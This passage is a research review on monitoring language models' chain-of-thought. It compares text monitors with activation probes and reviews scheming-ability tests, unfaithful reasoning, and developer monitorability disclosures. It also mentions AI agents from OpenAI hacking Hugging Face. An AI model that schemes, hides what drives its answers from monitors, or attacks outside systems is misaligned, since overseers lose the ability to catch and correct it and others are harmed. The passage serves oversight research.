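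An overall score for what a model can do without written reasoning is a poor substitute for testing specific abilities, because these abilities develop unevenly. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra scored 31% on sudoku without written reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 25%. On 97 open-ended problems about strategic scheming, Astra scored 85% and GPT-5.5 scored 36%. This result measures ability and does not show that Astra would scheme. Such tests should also include filler, such as having the model count before it answers, although the effect is hard to predict. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 points, but shorter counts lowered its score on another set of scheming problems by 10 to 14 points.

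If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, an overseer should be less reassured by reasoning that looks innocent, though the unchanged answer doesn't prove deceit. The thyroid model needed its reasoning and still left out part of what drove its answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that a model is being open.

Comparing responses with and without a suspected factor takes a lot of computation. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of processor time on fairly small models, so it makes sense to start with the few factors that would matter most, such as a job applicant's ethnicity.

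When a model can reach its answer without writing out its reasoning, monitors can also read its activations. Anwar and colleagues compared monitoring text with monitoring activations on harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two language models and a probe were given part of the model's reasoning and had to predict whether its final answer would be safe. The table shows the average of each one's accuracy on safe answers and on unsafe answers. Guessing would score 50%.

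| Set of requests | GPT-4.1-nano, reading text | Qwen3.5-35B, reading text | Probe, reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe did better on all three sets but still made many mistakes. Some were unavoidable because the model was still reasoning and either outcome was possible. A more basic limit is that probes need labeled examples of the behavior, whereas someone reading text can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for. A probe may also miss information that the model uses, or detect information that the model doesn't use.

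Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for conditional mutual information, which measures how much its reasoning adds to what the prompt already reveals about its output. On HarmBench, this raised the Qwen monitor's accuracy from 63.8% to 74.6% and the probe's from 71.4% to 80.2%, while the reasoning became shorter.

This reward can't help much with redundant reasoning on easy questions. If a model always gives the same output to a prompt, no text can add information about that output, not even an accurate description of the steps. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would last through further training, particularly as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

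Written reasoning is still worth monitoring. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use it for that purpose, but checking it before treating it as an explanation. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

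Davies and Bearman want developers to report regularly on five conditions for monitoring. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, be readable, be faithful, allow a monitor to catch harmful behavior, and add something to what the model's actions reveal. In auditing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they found that each condition had been reported on by at least one company, but no company had reported on all five. The thyroid results suggest that the necessity condition should cover specific harmful behaviors as well as complex tasks in general.

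The companies also rely mostly on private tests, which outsiders can't repeat or easily compare. Google DeepMind, for example, says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but calls the model's reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Both redundant and necessary reasoning could fit that description, so outsiders can't use it to judge how much the model could do if it wrote less.
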